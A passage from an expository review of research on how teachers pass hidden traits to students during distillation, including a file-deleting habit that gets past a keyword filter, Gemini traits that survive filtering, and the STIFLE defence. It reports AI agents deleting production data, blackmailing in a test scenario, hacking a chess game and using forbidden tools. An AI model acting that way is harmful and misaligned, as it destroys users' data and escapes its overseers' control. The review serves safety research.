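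Prompting the teacher is one of several ways to skew the data, and we can say a student "inherits" a trait only when comparing it with a control student shows that the teacher's trait made the difference.

The comparison matters because training on unbiased numbers also changes preferences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference could shift the probabilities of traits, especially traits whose initial probability made them unstable. It also found that preferences often spiked and reversed during training, so a single measurement at the end can mislead. Zhao and Zhong saw such a shift early in their colour experiments. Blue was the original model's overwhelming favourite, but after 43 steps it had become less likely under 29 of the 30 teachers, whatever colour they favoured.

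Several control students are better than one because results vary between runs. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation between their runs came from which numbers the teacher happened to generate, and much less came from randomness in the student's training.

The masking result is also a reason to filter the control student's data in the same way as the specialist's. Developers of specialists rarely use everything a teacher writes. They throw out wrong answers, duplicates and text that a grading model scores poorly. Random removal appears to be harmless, but a grading model doesn't remove text at random, and its filtering could in principle tilt the remaining data towards a trait. If only the specialist's data were filtered, a tester could blame the teacher for a habit that the filter caused.

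## A file-deleting habit passed to a student agent

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tried to pass on a habit of deleting files and accounts to a student that handles administrative tasks, using only text about tasks that need no deletion. This student is closer to a working specialist than one that continues lists of numbers, and the habit could do harm, unlike a preference for cats.

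The student is an agent, a language model that pursues a goal by calling software tools and reading what they return. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. It took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. Whatever caused that deletion, a company would want to know if its own agent had picked up a similar habit from a teacher.

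### Learning from a teacher's actions

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines agent distillation as the lasting transfer of a teacher agent's task-solving knowledge to a student agent. The knowledge can be stored in the student's weights, in files the student can reuse, such as scripts and notes, or in the software that controls the student. This section covers only knowledge stored in the weights.

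In one example, a coding agent has to make a program work with a new release of a library. The agent finds that the release removed a function, replaces that function everywhere, and breaks something else. It then undoes the change, makes a smaller one, and reruns all the tests. The exact patch is useless in any other program, so the student should learn the strategy: reproduce the fault, keep changes small, and undo anything that makes matters worse. The purpose of agent distillation is to pass on such habits, but nothing in the training separates a teacher's good habits from its bad ones.

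The training text consists of trajectories, each a record of one attempt at a task. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, write a trajectory as a series of thoughts r, actions a and observations o. Suppose the task is to work out what 100 dollars of Apple stock bought in 2010 was worth in 2020. An agent might reason that it needs the two prices, search for them, read the results and then write code to do the arithmetic. The loss for one trajectory is

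$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{student}}(r_t, a_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})$$

Here x is the task and τ<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything that happened before step t. The student reads the observations as part of τ<sub>&lt;t</sub> but doesn't learn to predict them, because they came from the tools. The loss covers only the teacher's thoughts and actions.

Kang's group trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on trajectories that a 32-billion-parameter teacher produced for 3,000 factual and mathematical questions. The student agents matched or beat models two to four times their size that had learned only from the teacher's written reasoning. The agents could look up facts and run calculations that a small model would otherwise have to get right from memory.

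Kang and colleagues threw out trajectories with wrong answers before training. Luo and colleagues also describe checks for invalid tool calls and redundant steps, and they warn that keeping only clean successes can remove the examples of a teacher recovering from a mistake. All of these filters, like the one in the deletion experiment, judge one trajectory at a time.

### From 150 deletion tasks to 100 ambiguous ones

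In the main experiment, the teacher and student both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, so distillation did not produce a smaller model.

To make the teacher, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 150 tasks that called for deletion, such as purging expired database records. The teacher then wrote 400 trajectories for 60 tasks that never call for deletion, such as listing files or writing a report. These trajectories were simpler than those of Kang's group, because each was only a short plan that named the tools to call, with no observations.

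The teacher deleted files even on the safe tasks. In one plan for recording the outcome of an incident review, it called a tool to delete the review file. A keyword filter discarded every trajectory that contained a word such as "delete", "remove", "purge" or "terminate". On average, 145 of the 400 trajectories remained, with about 1,600 words in total. That is far less text than the 10,000 number lists in a typical animal experiment.

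A fresh copy of Llama then trained on the surviving trajectories for four passes, using a rank-16 LoRA adapter. Finally, the researchers gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks. One of them says only that an account has unusual login activity. The student could terminate the account, but it could also suspend it, flag it for review or notify someone. The measure is the average probability of a destructive action over the tasks t:

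$$P_{\text{del}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{a \in A_{\text{delete}}} \pi(a \mid t)\Big]$$

A<sub>delete</sub> is the set of destructive actions, and π(a | t) is the probability that the agent takes action a. The researchers estimated this probability by classifying the first substantive action in each of 500 trials per student.

They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds for each pair of models, including a smaller Llama and Qwen2.5-7B:

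| Teacher → student | Average of three students | Original model | Gain in points | Each student, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B → Llama 8B | 35.5% | 1.2% | 34.3 | 8.8%, 37.8%, 59.8% |
| Llama 8B → Llama 3B | 16.6% | 3.6% | 13.0 | 0.0%, 21.8%, 28.0% |
| Llama 8B → Qwen 7B | 25.5% | 16.2% | 9.3 | 3.6%, 35.4%, 37.4% |
| Llama 3B → Llama 3B | 10.7% | 3.6% | 7.1 | 2.2%, 14.0%, 16.0% |
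| Llama 3B → Llama 8B | 16.0% | 1.2% | 14.8 | 5.2%, 20.2%, 22.6% |

The average rose for every pair, but individual students varied widely, and three of the fifteen were less destructive than the model they started from. With only three students per pair, the smaller average increases are weak evidence. The increase from Llama to Qwen, for example, is 9.3 points, which is less than its standard error of about 11 points.

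An earlier version of the paper tested only 20 tasks and reported a rate of 100% for the main student. The November 2026 revision reports 35.5%, and also finds transfer in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The deletion rate also depends heavily on the other actions available. With a single neutral alternative, the original model deleted 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With five alternatives, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%. A tester who offered only two options would find a difference of just 5.5 points between the models and might conclude that training had done little.

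### How much of it comes from the teacher

Some of the 34-point gain does not come from the teacher's deletion habit. To measure how much, the researchers trained two kinds of control student. The random control's teacher had been trained on 150 miscellaneous harmless tasks. The format-matched control's teacher had been trained on 150 tasks written in the same form as the deletion tasks, but with reversible actions as the answers.

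They also built a more realistic test. In the single-turn test above, the student writes one plan and the researchers classify its first substantive action. In the multi-turn test, the tool calls actually run, and the agent can investigate before it commits itself. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama:

| Model | Single-turn, destructive first action | Multi-turn, destructive first action | Multi-turn episodes ending in destruction |
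|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn test, the random control is 15 points more destructive than the original model, although its teacher had no deletion habit. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the training text. The original Llama writes plans of about 65 words with three or four tool calls. All the fine-tuned teachers write plans of about ten words with a single call, and their students learn to do the same. A student that commits to one action straight away will sometimes choose a destructive one, which counts in the single-turn test. When the agents could look around before acting, both controls fell to within two points of the original model.

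The choice of control also matters less in the multi-turn test. In the single-turn test, the trait accounts for 19 points after subtracting the random control's rate, but nearly 29 after subtracting the format-matched control's. The format-matched control isn't quite neutral, because its teacher practised reversible actions, which may have made its students less likely to delete files. In the multi-turn test, both subtractions give about 20 points, which is the best estimate of what the student inherited.

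The share of episodes that ended in destruction is harder to attribute to separate causes, because the two controls differ by about 6 points. But the student's rate is more than 22 points above either control's. The habit therefore persists after a change from writing plans to using live tools, and it affects what is left on the system afterward.

A 3-billion-parameter student of the 8-billion-parameter teacher ended 40.9% of its multi-turn episodes in destruction. The original 3-billion-parameter model already did so in 25.0%, so the student looks worse in absolute terms even though distillation changed it less.

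### Looking for the carrier

The simplest explanation for how 145 harmless plans could teach an agent to delete accounts would be that the filter missed something. To check, the researchers had another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, read the plans and flag anything that hinted at disposing of a resource, even if it was unsure. On a small trial set, the model flagged all five destructive plans that contained none of the filtered keywords, and did not flag the three harmless ones.

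This auditor found one bad plan in 1,200, a call to a tool named `purge_records()` that the keyword filter had missed. Students trained without that plan had an average destructive rate of 41.8%, up from 35.5%. Most of the rise came from one student, whose rate went from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing an example of deletion is unlikely to make a student more destructive, so the rise probably reflects how unstable the training is.

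In a related experiment in *Mechanist* (2026), a teacher with unsafe laboratory habits answered questions, and a filter kept only its safe answers. A student trained on these answers gave unsafe replies to 48.6% of laboratory safety questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% for the original model and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

If the plans contain no deletions, something else about them, such as their style, could carry the habit. Dang and colleagues found that a simple classifier based only on which words appeared in each plan could perfectly separate the deleting teacher's plans from the original model's, mostly by format words such as "use", "function" and "tool". But the control teachers write in the same clipped style, and their students barely delete more than the original model in the multi-turn test. Style can explain the extra 15 points in the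 single-turn test, but not the 20 points attributed to the trait.

The filter itself is a more interesting possible cause. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deleting teacher's plans in the three runs, but no more than 3 of the 400 plans from either control teacher. In the run that lost the most plans, the remaining ones covered only 22 of the 60 tasks. So the deleting teacher's student learned from a lopsided selection of tasks, while the control students did not.

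Selecting which examples a model trains on can give it a habit like this. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, which introduced the logit-linear selection mentioned earlier, used it to give models simple preferences, a new persona, or a habit of answering in another language. The same selected subset works on models with different architectures. If something similar happened here, an auditor could correctly approve every remaining plan and still miss the signal, because it would lie in which plans were missing.

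The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Assuming the paper lists the three runs in the same order throughout, the students whose data lost 84%, 39% and 68% of its plans to the filter had destructive rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so heavier filtering went with more deletion. The same relationship appeared in eight of ten sets of runs, but by chance at least eight of ten would agree in direction about 11% of the time. An obvious alternative is that a teacher with a stronger habit writes more deletions, and so loses more plans to the filter, but may pass on more of the habit for some other reason. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still passed, so heavy selection can't be necessary. A control student trained only on the tasks that survived the filter would be a more direct test.

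The last candidate is the teacher's choice of tools. On tasks in both corpora, classifiers could tell the deleting teacher's plans from the format-matched control's by the sequence of tools alone, though not perfectly. But the deleting teacher's surviving plans used less consequential tools than the control's, so a student that simply copied them should have become more cautious.

How the habit passes to the student therefore remains unclear. The researchers suggest that the text may contain no trace of it, because distillation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviours even when the text doesn't express them. This explanation resembles the steering-vector account of Blank and colleagues, though nobody has measured such a vector for the deletion habit.

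A chess experiment makes the idea more plausible. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a game that an agent can win only by hacking it, for instance by overwriting the board position. They then trained students only on the teacher's number lists, using its probabilities for each token. The students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The lists contained no tool calls, and the controls trained on lists in the same format, so an agent's habits can pass to a student without examples of its tool choices or planning style.

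### From one model family to another

An explanation based on similar weights does not easily account for transfer between different models. The Llama-to-Qwen result is too noisy to show whether the deletion habit can transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls*, the letter-counting ability described earlier did not pass from a Qwen teacher to a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

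The clearest evidence that an agent's dispositions can pass from teacher to student comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both teachers then answered thousands of science and engineering questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, using the same questions for each teacher, and used them to train students built on three different base models.

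The students got better at the subject they were trained on, and how often they avoided harm also moved towards their teacher's rate. On a test in which an agent can either advance its goal or avoid hurting someone, a student built on IBM's Granite 4.1 avoided the harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, 28.1% after learning from the other teacher, and 44.7% after learning from an unmodified Qwen3-32B.

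These are ordinary, correct answers that a developer would want in a specialist's training data. The student's base model also comes from a different company than the teacher's, as with Cisco's Antares models. The effect was not universal, since Granite students hardly differed from one another when their teachers were versions of a Mistral model.

Two standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students, so a developer who relied on them could easily have missed the change. The change did appear in another test of agents, in which the approved tool keeps failing and a forbidden one would work. When the forbidden tool's name made the harm obvious, students of the harm-accepting teacher used it more often than the other students did. The results were less consistent when the name sounded harmless.

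Tang and Yen also had more success identifying what carried the signal. Masking the divergence tokens, about 2% of the text, cut the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, while masking the same number of random tokens did not narrow it. This suggests that much of the signal in the science answers was in particular words, though a reader would find nothing suspicious about them. Nobody has reported this test on the deletion plans.

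### What did not pass on

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to delete files only when a certain phrase appeared in the task. Across three runs, it took a destructive action first in 18.4% to 64.4% of tasks with the phrase and in 6.0% to 11.6% of tasks without it. Its students did not pick up this conditional habit, and the effects were one percentage point or less.

That is not reassuring, because the experiment didn't give the habit a fair chance to pass. This teacher deleted things in only half of its training examples, so its own habit was weaker. A few hundred plans may also be too little text to pass on a conditional habit. In the original version of the French backdoor by Dubiński and colleagues, 90,000 number lists were enough if the student saw the teacher's probabilities. The student then gave French answers to 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and to none of the others.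 With the text alone, they used 4.5 million lists, and the first French answers appeared only after about 3.4 million.

The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. On tasks where deletion would clearly be wrong, such as one about an account under a legal hold, all but one group of students took a destructive action in 0% to 3% of trials. The remaining group did so in 14.1%. The habit changes what the student does when the instructions leave the choice open. A company could therefore reduce the danger by writing down what the agent must not delete, but it would have to anticipate those cases.

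Two other experiments used a command line, where the agent writes its own commands instead of choosing from a list of tools. In one, the habit was to use `chmod`, a command that changes who may use a file, before other commands that would also work. Students used it first more often than the original model in four of five pairings of models, and the control student did not. These tests covered only 20 tasks, once each, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

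The weakest result comes from TerminalBench, a set of 89 realistic command-line tasks. Here the teacher had learned to run `chmod 777`, which lets every user read, change and execute a file. The researchers replaced every such setting in the training data with a safer one. The teacher used `chmod 777` as its first permission command in 51.2% of the tasks it completed. The student did so in 2 of the 26 tasks in which it used `chmod`, and the original model never did. The researchers ran this evaluation with one seed. They say they can't distinguish the result from noise, and they don't rely on it.

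### What the student can still do

The deletion student kept almost all of its general ability:

| Test | Original model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.4% | 65.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.4% | 73.2% |

The student can still answer questions about history and chemistry because the original Llama could, although its teacher taught it nothing about either subject. Since it never lost this knowledge, it doesn't need a relearning test, and it has no capability bound by the definition used here. This is hardly surprising, since the student was trained with a small adapter for four passes over 1,600 words. A specialist trained on far more text might lose more.

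Keeping the training text narrow doesn't guarantee that the student gains only narrow abilities, either. In another *Beyond Owls* experiment, a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which the original model could not do. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answers to everyday instructions, and a filter removed all digits and anything related to the task. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text made predictions that explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the original examples. A student trained on the text alone learned the format of the answers but not how to predict the outputs.

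The deletion student has no dispositional bound either. It acquired a habit that its training text was supposed to exclude, and judging by the multi-turn controls, about 20 points of its rate of destructive first actions came from the teacher. It is less certain how much a commercial specialist would inherit. This teacher was trained on examples in which deletion was always correct, which gave it a far stronger habit than a developer would knowingly accept. A teacher with a milder habit would presumably pass on less. But a commercial specialist would train on far more than 145 trajectories, and benchmark scores like those in the table would give its developer no reason to look for a problem.

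## Gemini traits that survive the filtering of training data

Dang and colleagues planted the deletion habit in their teacher before testing whether a student would inherit it. Commercial models also have odd habits that nobody planted, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced three of them in Gemini 3 Flash. Two depended on which model had written the answers in the training data, and deleting the most obviously relevant examples did not remove them.

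### Which stage of training produces the habits

To build a chat model, developers pretrain a base model, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and finally reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's June 2026 post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the public versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions made by giving their base models SFT but no reinforcement learning.

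The tests included dilemmas about how an AI should act, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat. The team also tested the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only models scored much like the finished ones, so most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, and reinforcement learning seems to add little.

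The team didn't expect this result and doesn't claim that it holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. Many of the scores came from automated raters, which are language models that grade other models' answers, and the team says that many of the raters' detections in the user prompts were probably false. One reader of the post offered another explanation for the result, that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. Another asked how much pretraining contributes, which can't be determined from this comparison because every model in it had been through both stages.

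If another model wrote the SFT answers, a habit learned at this stage may have come from that teacher. In a second post that month, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reported that deleting the training answers that show the habit is often a surprisingly poor remedy, and investigated why.

### Three traits and four sets of answers

The first trait is doubt about the current date. The researchers used 800 prompts to ask Gemini to summarise documents from 2026, and an automated rater counted how often it expressed doubt, in its answer or reasoning, that the year was 2026. This fault is mild, but annoying when people use the model to summarise recent documents.

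The second trait is blackmail. The researchers modified a test by Anthropic, another AI company, in which an agent handling a firm's email discovers an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. They describe the scenario as highly contrived, and a model's blackmail rate in it is weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The test is still useful for comparing students that differ only in their training data.

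To measure the third trait, negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong. A rater scored the intensity of the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

They then compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, the latest OLMo research model, which shows none of the three traits after SFT. The two models differ in their base model, in the prompts used for SFT and in the answers to those prompts. Any of these differences could explain why only Gemini has the traits, so the researchers held two fixed and changed the third.

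The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and made four training sets that differed only in the answers. One set kept the original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three each used answers from one new teacher, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of two models from different Chinese companies, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set and ran the three tests on the resulting students. They also tested the three new teachers directly.

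Date doubt and blackmail both persisted when the student learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but neither did when it learned from Olmo's original ones. If they had appeared equally in all four students, the likely cause would have been the base model or the prompts. The Kimi and GLM students' rates also moved toward their teachers' rates, so the result does not depend on some peculiarity of the Olmo answers.

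The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did, however, and blackmailed more often. The researchers suggest that this set of prompts may pass on only some of a teacher's traits. A student could, for example, pick up the teacher's willingness to play along with a dramatic scenario but not whatever restrains the teacher in it.

The comparison with Olmo is weaker for blackmail, because the finished Olmo model almost never notices that it could blackmail anyone. Its clean record probably reflects a lack of ability. But inability doesn't explain the difference between the Gemini students. The student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and was the least likely to take it when it did notice.

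Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and with Olmo's prompts the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Part of it seems to come from pretraining, because the Gemini base model scored significantly higher than the Olmo base model after both were trained on Olmo data. The rest may come from something in Gemini's own SFT data, such as prompts that provoke frustrated answers or a lack of examples showing how to take criticism. The researchers did not investigate further.

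### Replacing answers works and deleting them doesn't

The next experiments mixed the two sets of answers. Suppose that a randomly chosen fraction f of the 10,000 prompts has Gemini's answers and the rest have Olmo's. If every answer contributes equally to a trait, the student's rate r should lie on a straight line between the rates of the two unmixed students:

$$r(f) = f\, r_{\text{Gemini}} + (1-f)\, r_{\text{Olmo}}$$

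Doubt about the date rose smoothly as the share of Gemini answers grew. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to require fewer Gemini answers than a linear trend would predict. Neither trait depended on a few decisive examples, since a random mixture would then have produced sudden jumps.

Some prompts nevertheless matter much more than others. An automated rater found 734 prompts to which Gemini or Olmo had given an answer that mentions a date. They make up 7.3% of the total, so by the formula, changing their answers should close about 7.3% of the gap between the two students. In fact, those answers decided whether the student had the trait. The researchers trained one student for each of these combinations:

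| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Does the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | No |

The pattern was the same for blackmail with the 540 prompts on which either model had played a role. Gemini's answers to those prompts were enough to produce blackmail even when all the other answers were Olmo's. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

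The researchers describe each set of prompts as both sufficient and necessary for its trait. The sets are sufficient but not always necessary, because the student in the third row doubts the date without being trained on any of the date prompts. The remaining Gemini answers can evidently produce the trait too, as long as nothing in the data counteracts them.

Replacing an answer removes Gemini's example and adds one of a model handling the same prompt differently. A student that has seen 734 documents and questions treated without suspicion has learned how to handle a date. Without such examples, it has to generalise from the rest of its training data, all of which came from Gemini. The researchers describe this as neighbouring behaviour leaking in to fill the gap.

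They also tried prompts that either model had refused, and prompts whose answers mentioned the possibility of being in a simulation. None of these sets affected date doubt more than its size would predict, but almost all of them affected blackmail. The smallest set was 89 refused prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety-related requests. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts increased blackmail, although they made up less than 1% of the data. The researchers think Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play roles, and that many parts of its output can teach a student to do the same.

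These results are preliminary, and the experiments cover one base model and one sample of prompts. Using replacement as a remedy would also require knowing which prompts to replace. Prompts about dates are an obvious place to look for the source of date doubt, but few people would have thought to search roleplay prompts for an explanation of blackmail.

### The same experiment with open models

In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated parts of the work with models that anyone can download. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo distribution, and students from other model families trained on the answers with LoRA.

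For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, which blackmails almost every time in a version of the scenario that gives the agent the goal of serving American interests. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Conmy also tested a trait that Google DeepMind had not, the denial of documented facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as Tiananmen. There the teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of the facts, and the student was a small Llama base model. The table gives the share of blackmail attempts in the first row and the share of facts denied in the second:

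| Teacher → student | Before training | After training | Related prompts dropped | With another model's answers on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 → Nemotron 3 | 4.7% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5 → Llama 3.2 | About 1% | Over 30% | About 35% | About 5% |

The blackmail row closely matches Google DeepMind's result. Conmy dropped 844 roleplay prompts, which had no effect. Having a model that rarely blackmails answer those prompts instead removed most, but not all, of the increase in blackmail.

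Censorship is harder to filter out. A rater found that only 4 of 20,000 answers touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, so the student must have picked up the habit from answers about other things. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content may be responsible. Because there was almost nothing to delete or replace, Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the data. The student's denial rate fell to about 5% when Gemma 3, a more honest model on this subject, answered the prompts, and rose to 48%, about the same as the teacher's, when Qwen answered them.

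Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 to a Qwen base model, whereas the choice of teacher hardly mattered in Google DeepMind's experiment. Conmy had first removed every answer that a rater scored 1 or higher out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68, clearly more than a control student that had learned from a Llama model. Removing about twice as many answers, by combining the judgements from several passes of the rater, reduced the average only to 0.63. These averages are low and come largely from scores of 1 and 2, although one student's output described its mind as "going around the drain". The two experiments used different teachers and students, so their results may not conflict.

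Some of Conmy's attempts failed. Blackmail did not pass to the Qwen base model, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was too small to handle the scenario. In one trial, the Llama model wrote dozens of emails in the voices of all the characters. The rater mistakenly reported blackmail because the model, writing as the executive, had threatened his mistress. Reading the transcript made the error obvious, but such errors are easy to miss when there are thousands of transcripts.

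This work does not independently confirm date doubt. Conmy tested eleven Google models on 64 documents each, and none of them ever doubted the date. Gemini 3 Flash was among them, so the test was probably too weak or differed from the original in some important detail. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post did find date doubt in Gemma models, but not much more than in a Qwen model.

### Why deletion might fail

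The most ordinary explanation is that the filters miss mild examples. A rater can catch an answer like "this document claims to be from 2026, which is impossible", but it may miss one that is a little too suspicious of the user's premises. A student could learn that milder attitude and then apply it to dates. Conmy's heavier filtering is some evidence against this explanation, since deleting the borderline answers barely helped. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the remaining examples could always be milder still.

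Another possible explanation is that the filtered training data leaves some behaviour unspecified, so the student does whatever the base model would have done. This could still explain negative emotion, which depended on the prompts, but the last row of the table of date prompts counts against it as an explanation for doubting the date. That student was also trained without date prompts, from the same base model, but it learned from Olmo's answers and did not doubt the date. How the students treat dates without date prompts must therefore come from the other answers in their training data.

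A third explanation is that the student infers what kind of character would have written the answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training a model to write code with security holes can lead it to talk about harming people, because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as the country did in the nineteenth century.

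Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why deletion would fail if this is right. Let A be a character that doubts the date and B one that doesn't. After n examples with prompts x and answers y, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 9,266 Gemini answers without a date is 1% more likely to come from A than from B. Together they favour A by a factor of 1.01 to the power of 9,266, or about 10<sup>40</sup>. Deleting the 734 date answers leaves that evidence intact. Replacing them could cancel it if each new answer were a little over 13% more likely to come from B than from A. An answer that deals with a date could easily be that informative.

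Training is not exact Bayesian inference. If it were, the persona explanation would predict that the student switches abruptly from one character to the other as the share of Gemini answers in a random mixture grows. Date doubt increased gradually instead, so if the persona explanation is correct, the character must shift by degrees. The researchers read the gradual increase as mild evidence for explanations of this kind, because it means that many answers contribute to the trait.

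The results count against the simplest persona explanations. If the students had learned a single quality of being like Gemini, all three traits should have appeared or disappeared together, and they didn't. Conmy tested another version, in which the Qwen student comes to believe that it is Gemma and behaves gloomily because it has read that Google's models are gloomy. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models' names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but left it just as gloomy. The student could still have inferred a gloomy character without attaching a name to it, and neither set of experiments can distinguish this from the student learning gloominess through many mild examples.

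### A different model family as protection

The researchers consider their result evidence against subliminal learning in the strict sense, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same initialisation. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initialisations, but doubt about the date and a tendency to blackmail still passed between them. A process that simply copied traits would also be unlikely to produce students that doubt the date less than their teachers but blackmail more.

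Newer results have weakened the argument from initialisation. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer through number lists even between Pythia models of different sizes, which cannot share initial weights. A shared starting point helped less in OLMo than in Pythia. Among students that exceeded every control, the typical gain was 9.6 points when the teacher was the same model and 2.5 points when it had different initial weights and different pretraining data. So subliminal learning is unlikely to be the main cause of the Gemini results, but different initialisations do not rule it out.

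Choosing a teacher from another model family as a precaution did not keep these traits out of the student. If subliminal learning was responsible, it can sometimes occur across families; if it wasn't, the traits passed by another route that changing families doesn't block. The steering vectors that carry a preference through digits are specific to one model, but an answer in which the teacher plays a role or questions a date has the same meaning for any student trained on it.

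Other experiments also show that choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher gives only partial protection. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher's hidden sentiments passed between families when its answers covered a broad range of everyday prompts. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher instructed to identify itself as a different model, such as GPT. Although the researchers removed all the relevant names from its text, a Gemma student trained on 100,000 examples ranked GPT first among its possible identities. The same happened with the other four identities they tried. Preferences for animals and plants passed between the two families less strongly and less reliably, so transfer depends on the kind of trait as well as the kind of text.

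The increase in the file-deletion habit from Llama to Qwen was too noisy to interpret. But Tang and Yen found that attitudes to harm also passed to the student under on-policy distillation, so a developer can't prevent this just by keeping the teacher's writing out of the training data.

For Cisco's Antares models, having a different base from their teacher therefore protects less against traits passed on through ordinary prose than through number lists. Their narrow subject may not help much either. Training a student almost entirely on security tasks in effect drops the prompts about roleplay, dates and Chinese politics, and dropping prompts did not keep the teacher's traits out of the Gemini students. The comparison is imperfect because the Gemini students still trained on more than 9,000 varied prompts, and a security student would see far less variety. But Tang and Yen's students picked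 up their teacher's attitude to harm from science and engineering answers alone. To change how a specialist behaves outside its subject, a developer may have to add some training examples from other subjects, written by a model that behaves well there.

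## Finding and blocking an inherited trait

Replacing a teacher's answers helps only if the developer knows which trait to look for and roughly which prompts carry it. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which a developer suspects that the teacher has an unwanted trait but doesn't know what it is. Its method, STIFLE, trains several students on different outputs from the same teacher and looks for a change they all share.

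### A change that every student shares

The method builds on a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any text from the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. A trait should therefore have much the same effect on a student whether the student trains on number lists or news summaries, while the skills it learns from the two should differ.

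The developer has the teacher write datasets for m different tasks and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. Subtracting the base model's weights from each student's gives m updates, Δ₁ to Δₘ. For any direction v in the space of weights, the coefficient c<sub>j</sub> measures how far update j moves along v. Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction as the variance of its coefficients divided by the square of their mean:

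$$\rho(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar{c}(v)^2}$$

They then estimate the trait's direction as

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

Here Δ̄ is the average update, and the matrix S measures how much the updates vary in each direction. Multiplying Δ̄ by the inverse of S in effect divides the average update in each direction by the variance in that direction.

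Suppose four updates move 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units along a trait direction, and 2, 2, 8 and 8 units along a perpendicular skill direction. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average update points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

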